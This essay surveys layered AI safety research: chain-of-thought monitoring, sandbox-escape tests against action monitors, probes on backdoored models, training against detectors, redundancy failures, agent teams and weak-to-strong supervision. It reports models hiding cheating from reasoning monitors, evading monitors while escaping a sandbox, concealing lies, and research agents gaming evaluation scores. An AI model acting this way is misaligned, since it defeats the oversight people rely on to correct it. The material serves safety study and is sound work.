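Monitoring was already getting harder by December 2026, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed at most about six minutes. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down has less need to write out a plan.

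Earlier research had found slower growth. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff estimate that the length of task a model can do without written reasoning has doubled roughly every year. Going from six minutes to 40 takes nearly three doublings. The two studies may not have used comparable tasks, so the growth rate hasn't necessarily changed.

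Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI's tests don't show how often models do this without being told. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better pretraining and some changes in network design improve silent reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over what a model writes. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects its models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

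If a model's reasoning stops being informative, developers can still monitor its actions. AISI tested this by asking models to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64 percent of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

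AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that is hard to conceal or needs long reasoning. Monitoring is less reliable for short, simple misbehavior, and AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

### Do these checks fail separately from training?

Training methods such as RLHF can fail when a model behaves well only where training can correct it, but a check on the model's internal activity might still work. The strongest evidence is Anthropic's experiment with probes on Hubinger's models, since safety training had already failed on every one of them. The probes detected misbehavior only as it was about to happen, so an inspection before release would have missed it unless someone had supplied the trigger. The behavior may also have been unusually easy to detect because the researchers had planted it.

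Training can also fail because people reward answers that are wrong but convincing. A supervised probe offers much less protection against this, because it learns from people's labels too. If nobody can tell that an answer is false, the reward model will learn to score it highly, and the probe may learn to classify it as honest. This is the human simulator problem again, and it can make both fail for the same reason. Similarly, the researchers trained Anthropic's probe on another classifier's labels, so it may have copied some of that classifier's mistakes.

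Written reasoning is even less separate from training, because the process that shapes a model's behavior also shapes what it writes. Further training may also change how a model represents a concept internally, so a probe that once worked could miss the concept. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for AISI based on interviews with 25 experts, recommends measuring this drift. It describes methods that examine a model's internals as a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

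They also advise developers to keep their most informative evidence out of training, so that a model doesn't learn to satisfy its own monitor, and to check that this evidence won't fail for the same reasons as the evidence used in training. A probe kept out of training meets the first requirement, but not the second if the probe and the reward model learned from the same people. Taylor still lists finding out which monitoring methods share failures among the problems researchers should work on next. To find this out for training, researchers would need models whose misalignment arose without anyone planting it and survived safety training, and they would have to run each check on the same cases.

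## Can an added layer make a system less safe?

In most of the calculations so far, a layer that fails leaves the system no worse off than it was without it, but real protections can also cause harm. After September 11, 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. An added part can cause what engineers call a common-mode error, a failure that disables all the other parts. People may become less careful because they expect a colleague to notice any problem (shirking). An organization that feels well protected may also take bigger risks (overcompensation).

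### Layers that cause failures

Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan's example of a common-mode error, which concerns the number of engines on an airliner. An extra engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also explode and destroy them. Sagan assumes that 40 percent of engine failures are destructive in this way. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines instead of three or more.

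Suppose each of $N$ engines fails with probability $p$, and a fraction $c$ of those failures destroy the plane. If the engines fail independently, the chance of losing the plane is:

$$1-(1-cp)^N + \big((1-c)p\big)^N$$

The first two terms give the chance that at least one engine fails destructively, and the last is the chance that all of them simply stop. The table uses a failure rate of 10 percent, which is far too high for a real engine but matches the earlier examples.

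| Engines or layers | 40% of failures are destructive | 1% of failures are destructive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 8.2% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 11.5% | 0.40% |
| 4 | 15.1% | 0.41% |
| 10 | 33.5% | 1.0% |

In the beta-factor model, a shared cause sets a minimum risk that extra layers can't reduce. Here, each layer adds its own chance of destroying the system, so the risk rises beyond some number of layers.

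One part's failure can cause others to fail, as when the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded in July 1989. The other two engines still had enough thrust to fly, but shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems, even though each had its own pumps and fluid. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) distinguishes such cascading failures from failures with a common external cause. Testing AI safeguards separately can reveal cases that they all miss, but not cascading failures.

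A protection can also give an attacker a way in, because it usually needs access to whatever it protects. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. This doesn't show that the sites would have been safer without guards, since the database can't include the thefts that guards prevented. But an AI monitor that can read every agent's work and change its permissions poses a similar risk if someone takes control of it.

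### Methods that interfere with each other

In the comments on *Towards Hodge-podge Alignment*, Nardo proposed a rule of thumb: if adding a method makes one combination safer, adding it to another shouldn't make that one less safe. Nardo also said the rule would probably fail for some methods of keeping an AI correctable. These methods let people change the AI's internal state, so an AI that gained access to them and to interpretability tools could modify itself. The same tools could therefore be useful with a weak model but dangerous with a capable agent that can reach the servers they run on.

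DragonGod's conjecture about "well-constructed" combinations doesn't rule this out, because developers would still have to find out which combinations qualify.

Methods can also interfere because they assume different kinds of training. Dung and Mai explain that amplification is supposed to be safe because everything the stronger AI can do comes from human supervision. A pretrained model has learned most of its abilities from other data, so developers could still train it with amplification, but they could no longer use that argument for its safety. Debate has a similar problem. Kenton's experiment started from a model that was already trained, so its results are evidence about debate applied to a trained model rather than about debate as a complete training process.

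Even a simple instruction can interfere with another. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) describes simulations of groups of language models in 16 languages. The researchers added an instruction meant to correct the harmful effects of an earlier alignment instruction, but those effects got worse. This is weak evidence about the cause, because checks that the instructions had worked as intended failed on all three models.

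### Training against a detector

Training a model on a detector's verdicts is the best-studied way to lose the detector as a safety layer. Suppose a model cheats on 100 of every 1,000 tasks, and a detector catches 90 of those cases. Developers then penalize the model whenever the detector catches it. The model might stop cheating. It might instead stop only the kinds of cheating that get caught, leaving the 10 cases that the detector misses. Or it might replace the 90 cases with cheating that the detector can't see, and still cheat on 100 tasks.

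The detector reports no cheating in any of these cases, so developers can no longer use its reports to tell them apart. In the second case, the model cheats much less, but as many cheats get past the detector as before. In the third, ten times as many get past it. The detector is now part of the training, so the developers need another check.

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported the third outcome after penalizing a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Later experiments had mixed results, and in some the reasoning stayed readable.

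*Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference by separating rewards for the final answer from rewards for the written reasoning. The two conflict if a model can get a high reward for its answer only by doing something that its reasoning is penalized for mentioning. This happens when a programming task rewards cheating on the tests and a monitor penalizes any mention of cheating. If the monitor instead rewarded writing in capital letters, the rewards wouldn't conflict, because the model could still describe its cheating in capitals. Rewarding sound steps can improve both the reasoning and the answer.

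The researchers classified the rewards before training models on two tasks, tracking coin flips and hiding a backdoor in code. The models' reasoning became much less useful to a monitor only when the rewards conflicted. Conflicting rewards were also harder to optimize, which may be why some earlier experiments didn't produce hidden reasoning. A developer who wants to penalize cheating in the reasoning should therefore first make sure the task no longer rewards cheating.

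The training method also matters when the detector looks for lies. FAR.AI's *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that training with a lie detector can make a model either honest or evasive. One method compares several answers to the same question, so a model can discover that undetected lies get the highest reward. Another uses only one pair of answers per question, which makes this harder to discover. The penalty for drifting from the original model also helps keep models honest, so with a weaker penalty, training with a lie detector could teach a model to hide its lies rather than stop lying.

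### Repairing a check, and breaking one by accident

Developers may be able to restore some of what a monitor has lost. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, started with a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and conceal it from a monitor of its reasoning. The monitor caught only 1.4 percent of the cheating. They then trained the model to write reasoning that reveals more about its answer. For each prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ pairs of reasoning $z$ and output $o$, and pair $i$ earns:

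$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid x,z_i) - \log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i \mid x,z_k)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to an output, and $|o_i|$ is the output's length. The reward is high when a piece of reasoning makes its own output much more likely than the other pieces of reasoning do. Reasoning that would fit any answer gets almost no reward. Because no monitor provides feedback, the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. A second penalty discourages the model from changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, which would happen if it invented a private code.

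After this training, the monitor caught 37.4 percent of the cheating, while its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. Training the model simply to write more raised the share caught to just 3.9 percent. The repair was partial, since the monitor still missed most of the cheating. Without the second penalty, the monitor caught 54.5 percent, but its false alarm rate rose to 20.1 percent.

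A developer can repair a check only after noticing that it is damaged. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the reward in about 8 percent of training episodes. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic had already found a smaller error of the same kind in Opus 4.6.

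Inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward system received would probably have revealed the larger error. With 8 percent of examples exposed, the chance of finding at least one exposed example is $1-0.92^{100}$, or 99.98 percent. The smaller error affected fewer than 0.01 percent of examples, so the same inspection would have had at most a 1 percent chance of finding it. Redwood Research also suggests changing only the reasoning in an episode, then checking whether the reward changes.

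Nobody knows how much these errors changed the models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's, but that the accidental training isn't the main reason. Anthropic also relied little on written reasoning in its risk report. A company that relied on it more could have kept trusting a monitor that its own training had weakened.

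### When nobody takes responsibility

Redwood Research speculates that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel, and that nobody was directly responsible for checking that none of the tasks exposed the reasoning. This resembles the shirking that Sagan describes. Unlike backup machines, people may relax when they know that someone else is also on guard.

Sagan illustrated this with a guard who is 75 percent effective alone and loses 15 percentage points with each added colleague. If the guards otherwise fail independently, two are 84 percent effective together, four are 76 percent effective, and six are useless. Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that this collapse depends on an arbitrary assumption. If each new colleague instead reduces a guard's effectiveness to 85 percent of what it was, the group's effectiveness peaks at about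 92 percent with five guards and then declines slowly. If each reduces it to 95 percent of what it was, six guards are more than 99 percent effective. Nobody had published data showing which assumption was most accurate.

AI agents can neglect shared responsibilities too, and researchers can measure this more easily. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In one task, they had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so each had to miss the safety target or exceed the budget. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching the required 27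 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

With Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behavior in a team was therefore hard to predict from its behavior alone or in a team on a different task.

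The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the coders tended to stay within their own. They were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, notice harm to patients, or fix the harm they noticed. Earlier work on the same tasks, *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), found that single agents usually built hard-coded safeguards into the news recommender, while teams almost never did, so dividing the work had removed a layer of protection from the product.

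The table shows how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, averaged over the models. It also shows how much of that gain remained after the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
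| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Team with a lead and a document | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. Most of the gain from the lead disappears after the adjustment, which suggests that the lead helped by testing the program and fixing its problems. The manager's safety document apparently helped by making coders more cautious in their own parts. Together, the two measures caught more cases than either did alone, but fewer than the sum of their separate gains. This is one of the few measured examples of safeguards working better together than alone.

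Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the whole system didn't reliably help either. This result comes closest to a test of extra layers, and it suggests that adding reviewers achieves little if none of them has to make sure the whole system is safe.

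The comparison with Sagan's guards is imperfect because the guards all do the same job, while the coders had different ones. A coder who stays within an assigned part is also following instructions, which is usually what developers want. The responsibility explanation was much weaker in the news task. All five models were versions of Claude. An AI model labelled the agents' behavior after learning how each run had ended, which could have biased its labels. It did have to support every label with a quotation.

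### Taking more risk because of a backup

Sagan's best-known example of overcompensation is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after two rubber seals failed in unusual cold. Managers at Thiokol, the company that made the booster rocket, at first supported a delay. According to Farnam Street's extracts from Sagan's article, four of them changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. They hadn't considered that the cold could weaken both. Other researchers blame pressure to launch, or rules that had gradually made the danger seem acceptable, so the backup seal may not have been decisive.

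Sagan also cites research finding that childproof caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. The evidence about AI companies is less direct, but companies like OpenAI have policies that make a model's release depend on whether its safeguards pass a review, so a safeguard that looks good enough can lead to wider use.

If a safeguard leads a company to run more AI agents, its effect on the total risk depends on how well it works. Suppose a company would run 100 agents without a safeguard, but runs 1,000 with one because it believes the safeguard makes each agent ten times safer. If the company is right, the total risk stays the same. If the safeguard only halves the risk from each agent, the total risk is five times what it would have been with 100 agents and no safeguard.

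A safeguard that works today may also stop working while the company still relies on it. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues identify more than twenty ways in which AI systems could become harder to oversee. Safety cases already depend on some of the properties that could be lost.

### False alarms and complexity

Layers that interact can also block more harmless requests than their separate false-alarm rates suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests of their individual safeguards predicted that the full stack would refuse 60 percent of harmless requests, but it refused 83 percent. These requests were easy to mistake for harmful ones, so the rate in ordinary use would probably be much lower. But the developers had set each adjustable safeguard to block only 1 percent of a separate collection of general instructions, so a false-alarm rate measured on one set of requests can be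 a poor guide to the rate on another.

Extra alarms can also make a system less safe if people have to investigate them. Suppose a monitor flags 90 percent of harmful actions and raises 1,000 alarms a day, as many as the staff can check. Adding a second monitor raises the share flagged to 95 percent but doubles the alarms. If the staff check half of them at random, they find only 47.5 percent of the harmful actions. They could avoid most of this loss by checking the most suspicious alarms first, but only if the monitors rank them well.

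OscarD adds that every extra layer makes it harder to think about the defenses as a whole, and that interactions between layers give attackers more to exploit. Four layers have six possible pairwise interactions, and ten have 45. A safety case for ten layers has to show that none of these interactions is dangerous, and may have to cover larger groups too. A simple part can also cause trouble. In 1966, a safety device at the Fermi nuclear reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, nearly causing a meltdown.

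### Careful design or fewer layers?

None of this proves that developers should use fewer layers. Bunn points out that Sagan's argument shows only that the number of guards needs careful thought. Extra guards can make each other more effective. A larger force may stand and fight when a few guards might run away because they expect to lose. It also has enough people that nobody has to work alone on a critical task, and one traitor matters less among twenty guards than among five. Yellman likewise argues that an earlier article, which others identify as Sagan's, overemphasized the dangers of redundancy.

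Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer. In the simulation, adding guards reduced security when it also let in more infiltrators than the organization could control. Shirking wasted effort and made that problem worse. Overcompensation didn't reduce security by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to infiltrators. These results follow from assumptions rather than data, but they suggest dealing with common-mode errors first.

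Careful design can sometimes mean fewer layers, as it did for Boeing. Suppose an existing stack fails with probability $P$, a new layer misses a fraction $m$ of the cases that get past it, and the new layer causes a failure of its own with probability $h$. If these probabilities are small, the new layer makes the system safer when:

$$P(1-m) > h$$

A new layer has to be safer when the system it is added to is already reliable. If a system fails 1 percent of the time and the layer catches half of those failures, the layer is worth adding as long as it causes failures less than 0.5 percent of the time. If the system fails only once in 10,000 cases, the same layer has to cause failures less than once in 20,000.

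American nuclear sites already stage mock attacks, and Bunn suggests using them to measure how the number of guards affects security. The guards know these are exercises, so they may shirk less than usual. AI developers can repeat the same attack many times with and without a new layer, though a model that recognizes the test may also behave better than usual.

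## How should a researcher judge a failed proposal?

Developers can test a new layer by attacking a system with and without it, but only after someone has built the layer. Before then, a researcher has to decide from arguments and small experiments whether a proposal with a known failure deserves more work. Researchers use several standards for this, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same proposal.

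### One plausible failure

Paul Christiano uses the strictest standard. In *My research methodology*, he describes playing both builder and breaker, first thinking of an alignment method and then trying to think of a story in which it produces an AI that deceives people and resists correction. He rejects the method if he finds such a story, or if the method would make the AI uncompetitive. The story needn't be likely. When Rohin Shah asked how compelling it had to be, Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone proves it implausible.

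Human feedback fails this test because an AI might fake what the cameras show, as in the diamond puzzle. Christiano thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually, but didn't know whether or when it would.

Some stories about how a proposal could fail turn out to be impossible. Christiano imagined one for imitative generalization, a proposal to search for a model of the world that people can understand and that still predicts the AI's data. In the story, the AI simulates the world atom by atom and never learns the concepts people use. This is impossible because no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. But a less extreme version of the story was still possible, so Christiano went back to improving or replacing the proposal.

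He works this way because thinking of one way a method could fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice. He can also use very simple cases, and a method that survives this test has a good chance of working however AI develops. He put the chance of finding such a method at 25 to 50 percent, and expected that if he didn't find one, he would at least identify some simple cases where misalignment seems inevitable.

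Christiano's approach ignores how often a method would fail, how soon, and how much good it would do first. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* describes this as worst-case reasoning. Researchers could also play the builder/breaker game with probabilities, so that the breaker has to show that a failure is likely enough to matter. Christiano wanted practical work to continue alongside theoretical work, partly because he saw perhaps a 50 percent chance that no big theoretical insight was coming.

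### Standards for using and funding a method

Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, asks what happens to a method when an AI's capability changes. *Robustness to scaling down more important than I thought* builds on Garrabrant's idea, which covers three kinds of change:

- **Scaling up:** the AI becomes much more capable, which is where RLHF fails.
- **Scaling down:** the AI is less capable than the method assumes. An AI that does only what it predicts people would approve of may be safe if its predictions are perfect, but dangerous if they are poor.
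- **Relative scale:** one part of the system improves faster than another. If one part suggests plans and another looks for flaws, a much better suggester may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

Garrabrant accepts that developers may have to use methods that aren't robust to scale, but wants them to know that they're doing so and not push those methods too far. One reader worried that someone with a bright but flawed idea would see that it doesn't scale and scrap it, when more experienced people could have repaired it.

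Beren Millidge would ask whether a method improves the chance of success enough to justify the resources it takes, how correlated it is with other measures, and how well it covers their weaknesses. A method can do well on all of these and still have an obvious counterexample.

Dung and Mai are mainly concerned with what to research next. They would often favor a technique that fails under different conditions than the leading techniques do, even if it fails more often. They want publicly funded projects to consider Scientist AI and amplification, which private companies probably won't pay for, and they think Scientist AI is the more tractable of the two. They say AI companies are well placed to find out whether debate can work with the usual training process. They also want more research on how alignment training generalizes, since six of the seven techniques they consider depend on it.

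OscarD would prefer a single strong argument for a superintelligence's safety. OscarD also points out that small efforts can have increasing returns, so someone with only one researcher might do best to assign them to a single layer.

RLHF fares very differently under these standards. Christiano's test rules it out as a complete solution. It is easily worth using by Millidge's standard, because it is cheap and works on many current tasks. Dung and Mai's standard gives little reason to fund another method like it. All three judgments can be right, because Christiano wants to know whether to keep searching, Millidge wants to know what to deploy, and Dung and Mai want to know what to fund.

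### Six checks

A researcher who has to make all these decisions can combine the standards by checking a failed proposal in this order:

1. Name the failure condition. "It won't scale" is too vague to test, but "it fails once raters can't tell which answers are true" gives developers something to look for. A breaker's story is most useful here.
2. Ask whether anyone could detect the condition in time. A failure that shows up in ordinary tests is much less dangerous than one that first appears when an AI can no longer be corrected.
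3. Ask what the other layers do in that condition. Their average failure rates can mislead, and a weak layer that fails in different cases may add more than a strong one.
4. Separate the mechanism from its lost guarantee. Debate lost its original guarantee when obfuscated arguments appeared, but a critic can still help a judge.
5. Count the costs, including lost performance, development time and any new failures the method could cause.
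6. Set a condition for dropping it, before the next results arrive. Otherwise its supporters can always ask for one more experiment.

The first three checks determine whether the proposal can serve as a layer. If it can't, the fourth may still reveal a useful component. Drawbacks come late in the order because nobody can judge whether they are acceptable without knowing what the method provides.

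A simple calculation shows why the first check isn't enough. Let $c$ be the chance that the failure condition arises, $d$ the chance that developers detect it in time, and $m$ the chance that the other layers fail too if they don't. The remaining risk is:

$$R = c\,(1-d)\,m$$

Suppose one method has a 30 percent chance of meeting its failure condition, but developers would notice nine times in ten, and the other layers would fail in a fifth of the cases they missed. Its remaining risk is 0.6 percent. Another method has a 5 percent chance of meeting its failure condition, but nobody would notice and no other layer would work. Its remaining risk is 5 percent, about eight times as high. Nobody can estimate these numbers well for future AI systems, but even rough guesses can change which method looks better.

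### Weak-to-strong generalization

Weak-to-strong generalization is a good test of the checks because it has both encouraging results and well-understood failures. The idea is that people may be able to train an AI that knows more than they do, because their labels only have to draw out knowledge it already has. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by using a small model's labels in place of human ones.

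They first trained the small model on correct answers, then used its imperfect answers to train a much larger one, the student. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. If the small model scores $w$, the student $s$ and the comparison copy $c^*$, the performance gap recovered is:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{s-w}{c^*-w}$$

A student scores 0 if it does no better than its supervisor, and 1 if it does as well as it would have by learning from correct answers. If the supervisor gets 60 percent, the student 75 percent, and a student that learned from correct answers 90 percent, then the first student has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5.

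Students almost always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, they recovered more than 20 percent of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. Burns and colleagues then rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent.

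The method did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is what a reward model does in RLHF. On that task it usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap. On chess puzzles, it recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors. Training a series of models, each a little larger than the last, helped with chess but not with reward modelling. Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept and didn't recommend deploying them.

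### Applying the checks

The proposal fails mainly when the student learns to predict its supervisor's mistakes instead of what the supervisor meant. Such a student is the "human simulator" described in work on eliciting latent knowledge. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data, the simplest form of training would make the student imitate its supervisor perfectly and so perform no better.

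They also give two reasons why the problem may be worse with future models. Future models will probably have learned a great deal about how people think, which makes human mistakes easier to copy. And today's models were pretrained on many human-level answers, so that level of ability may be unusually easy to draw out, while superhuman knowledge might be harder to reach.

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy at reward modelling often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping at the peak would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap, but finding the peak requires correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman model wouldn't have.

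A student that agrees with its supervisor more often than the supervisor is right must be copying some of its mistakes, which is a partial warning sign. For example, if the supervisor is right 70 percent of the time and the student agrees with it 80 percent of the time, the student must be copying at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues often found agreement this high relative to the supervisor's accuracy. But to use this sign, a developer would have to know how accurate the supervisor is on the hard cases, and a student can also copy many mistakes while agreeing less often.

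The methods usually combined with weak-to-strong training wouldn't add much protection. Reward models and supervised probes can learn the same mistakes if they use labels from the same people, and Dung and Mai list weak-to-strong training as failing under every condition where RLHF does. Limits on what an AI can access would make a better second layer of protection because they don't depend on those labels.

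The technique never came with a guarantee, but its mechanism has been useful to later researchers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to recognise questions the strong model can already answer, so that developers can avoid using weak labels for them. A classifier trained on one set of science questions also worked to some degree on other subjects and difficulty levels.

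The technique takes little extra effort because it uses ordinary fine-tuning. Its effect on the strong model's other abilities is less clear. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a simplified network and finds that training its first layer this way preserves the features it needs for other tasks. The paper leaves open whether training the second layer would also preserve performance on those tasks, but suggests that penalizing large changes to that layer might help.

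### Where weak-to-strong training stands now

The best results now come from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the task of predicting which chat answers people prefer, and recovered 23 percent of the performance gap. Nine Claude agents recovered 97 percent in five days, for about $18,000.

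One of the agents' methods, which recovered 93 percent, reused contrast-consistent search, a technique that had proved unreliable for its original purpose of finding out what a model believes. The method used it only to help decide which weak labels to trust, which is a much easier task.

The 97 percent figure probably overstates the progress. The agents could submit answers to the same test as often as they liked, and some cheated. For example, they kept the luckiest of many training runs, or changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

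Tests on new problems are better evidence. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' top-performing methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by only half a point, which could easily be noise. They suspect they drew too little information from the model, so the trial doesn't rule the method out.

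By these checks, weak-to-strong training isn't ready to serve as a layer, but it is worth funding as a source of components. A researcher could sensibly drop a particular version if it fails to beat simple baselines on a large model and a fresh dataset after its developers have fixed any problem they identified beforehand. Wen's production trial would then count as a first failure, and the version tested would get one more attempt.

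### How reliable are expert judgments?

Several of these checks require guessing how a method will behave, and experts often disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to rate 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers rated each proposal, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal of a pair only 53 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Agreement was no higher after discussion, at 49 percent. But when researchers were still strongly confident after a discussion, others agreed with them 68 percent of the time.

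For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with 77 percent of these choices. A more direct comparison gives 83 percent, but it covers only 50 of the pairs. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, matched 60 percent of the choices, and most of the others did about as well as chance.

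The 77 percent figure therefore describes unusually clear cases, and it measures agreement, not whether the preferred research would have succeeded. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form considered opinions. Before the discussions, the researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each. Someone who spent a week on a failed proposal might judge it more reliably.

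In 17 percent of the disagreements in the recorded discussions, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Writing down a precise failure condition might prevent some of these. The largest group, 23 percent, came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. Experiments could settle some of these. Another 21 percent arose because researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success. Agreeing first on whether the decision is about deployment or funding might help. Nobody seems to have tested whether such checks make researchers agree more.

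### Testing instead of guessing

When a failure is measurable, testing many methods may take less effort than arguing about them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten problems to reduce in small models, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents tried 1,601 methods, and for all ten problems the top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen.

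The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

The comparison favored the agents because they could improve a method after seeing its score, and the people couldn't. Chen and colleagues also warn that the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good, the luckiest would still score more than two and a half standard deviations above average. The researchers confirmed cheating in 2.4 percent of the attempts, mostly by agents that reran the same method to try to get a better score.

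The tests could also miss real side effects. Every winning method made the model worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of the ten problems. The methods still passed because the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A researcher who looked only at whether a method passed would have missed these drops.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version of Opus scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training. This is encouraging for weak-to-strong supervision, but the two models were very close in capability, and the audit provided a score to aim for.

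The newsletter Import AI (2026) says the real question is when machines will be able to propose their own research directions effectively. Agents that started from a human idea did no better on Chen's measurable problems than agents that chose their own. But assigning each agent a different broad direction helped a lot in Wen's experiment, because otherwise the agents soon converged on a few similar methods.

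Agents can't run the same kind of search for a failure that has no benchmark, such as one that appears only in more capable models, so researchers still have to rely on judgment for those proposals. But testing by agents could improve the record they work from. Researchers usually publish only their successes, while Wen's agents logged every failed attempt, so someone who wanted to revive one of those methods could see which version had failed and on what.
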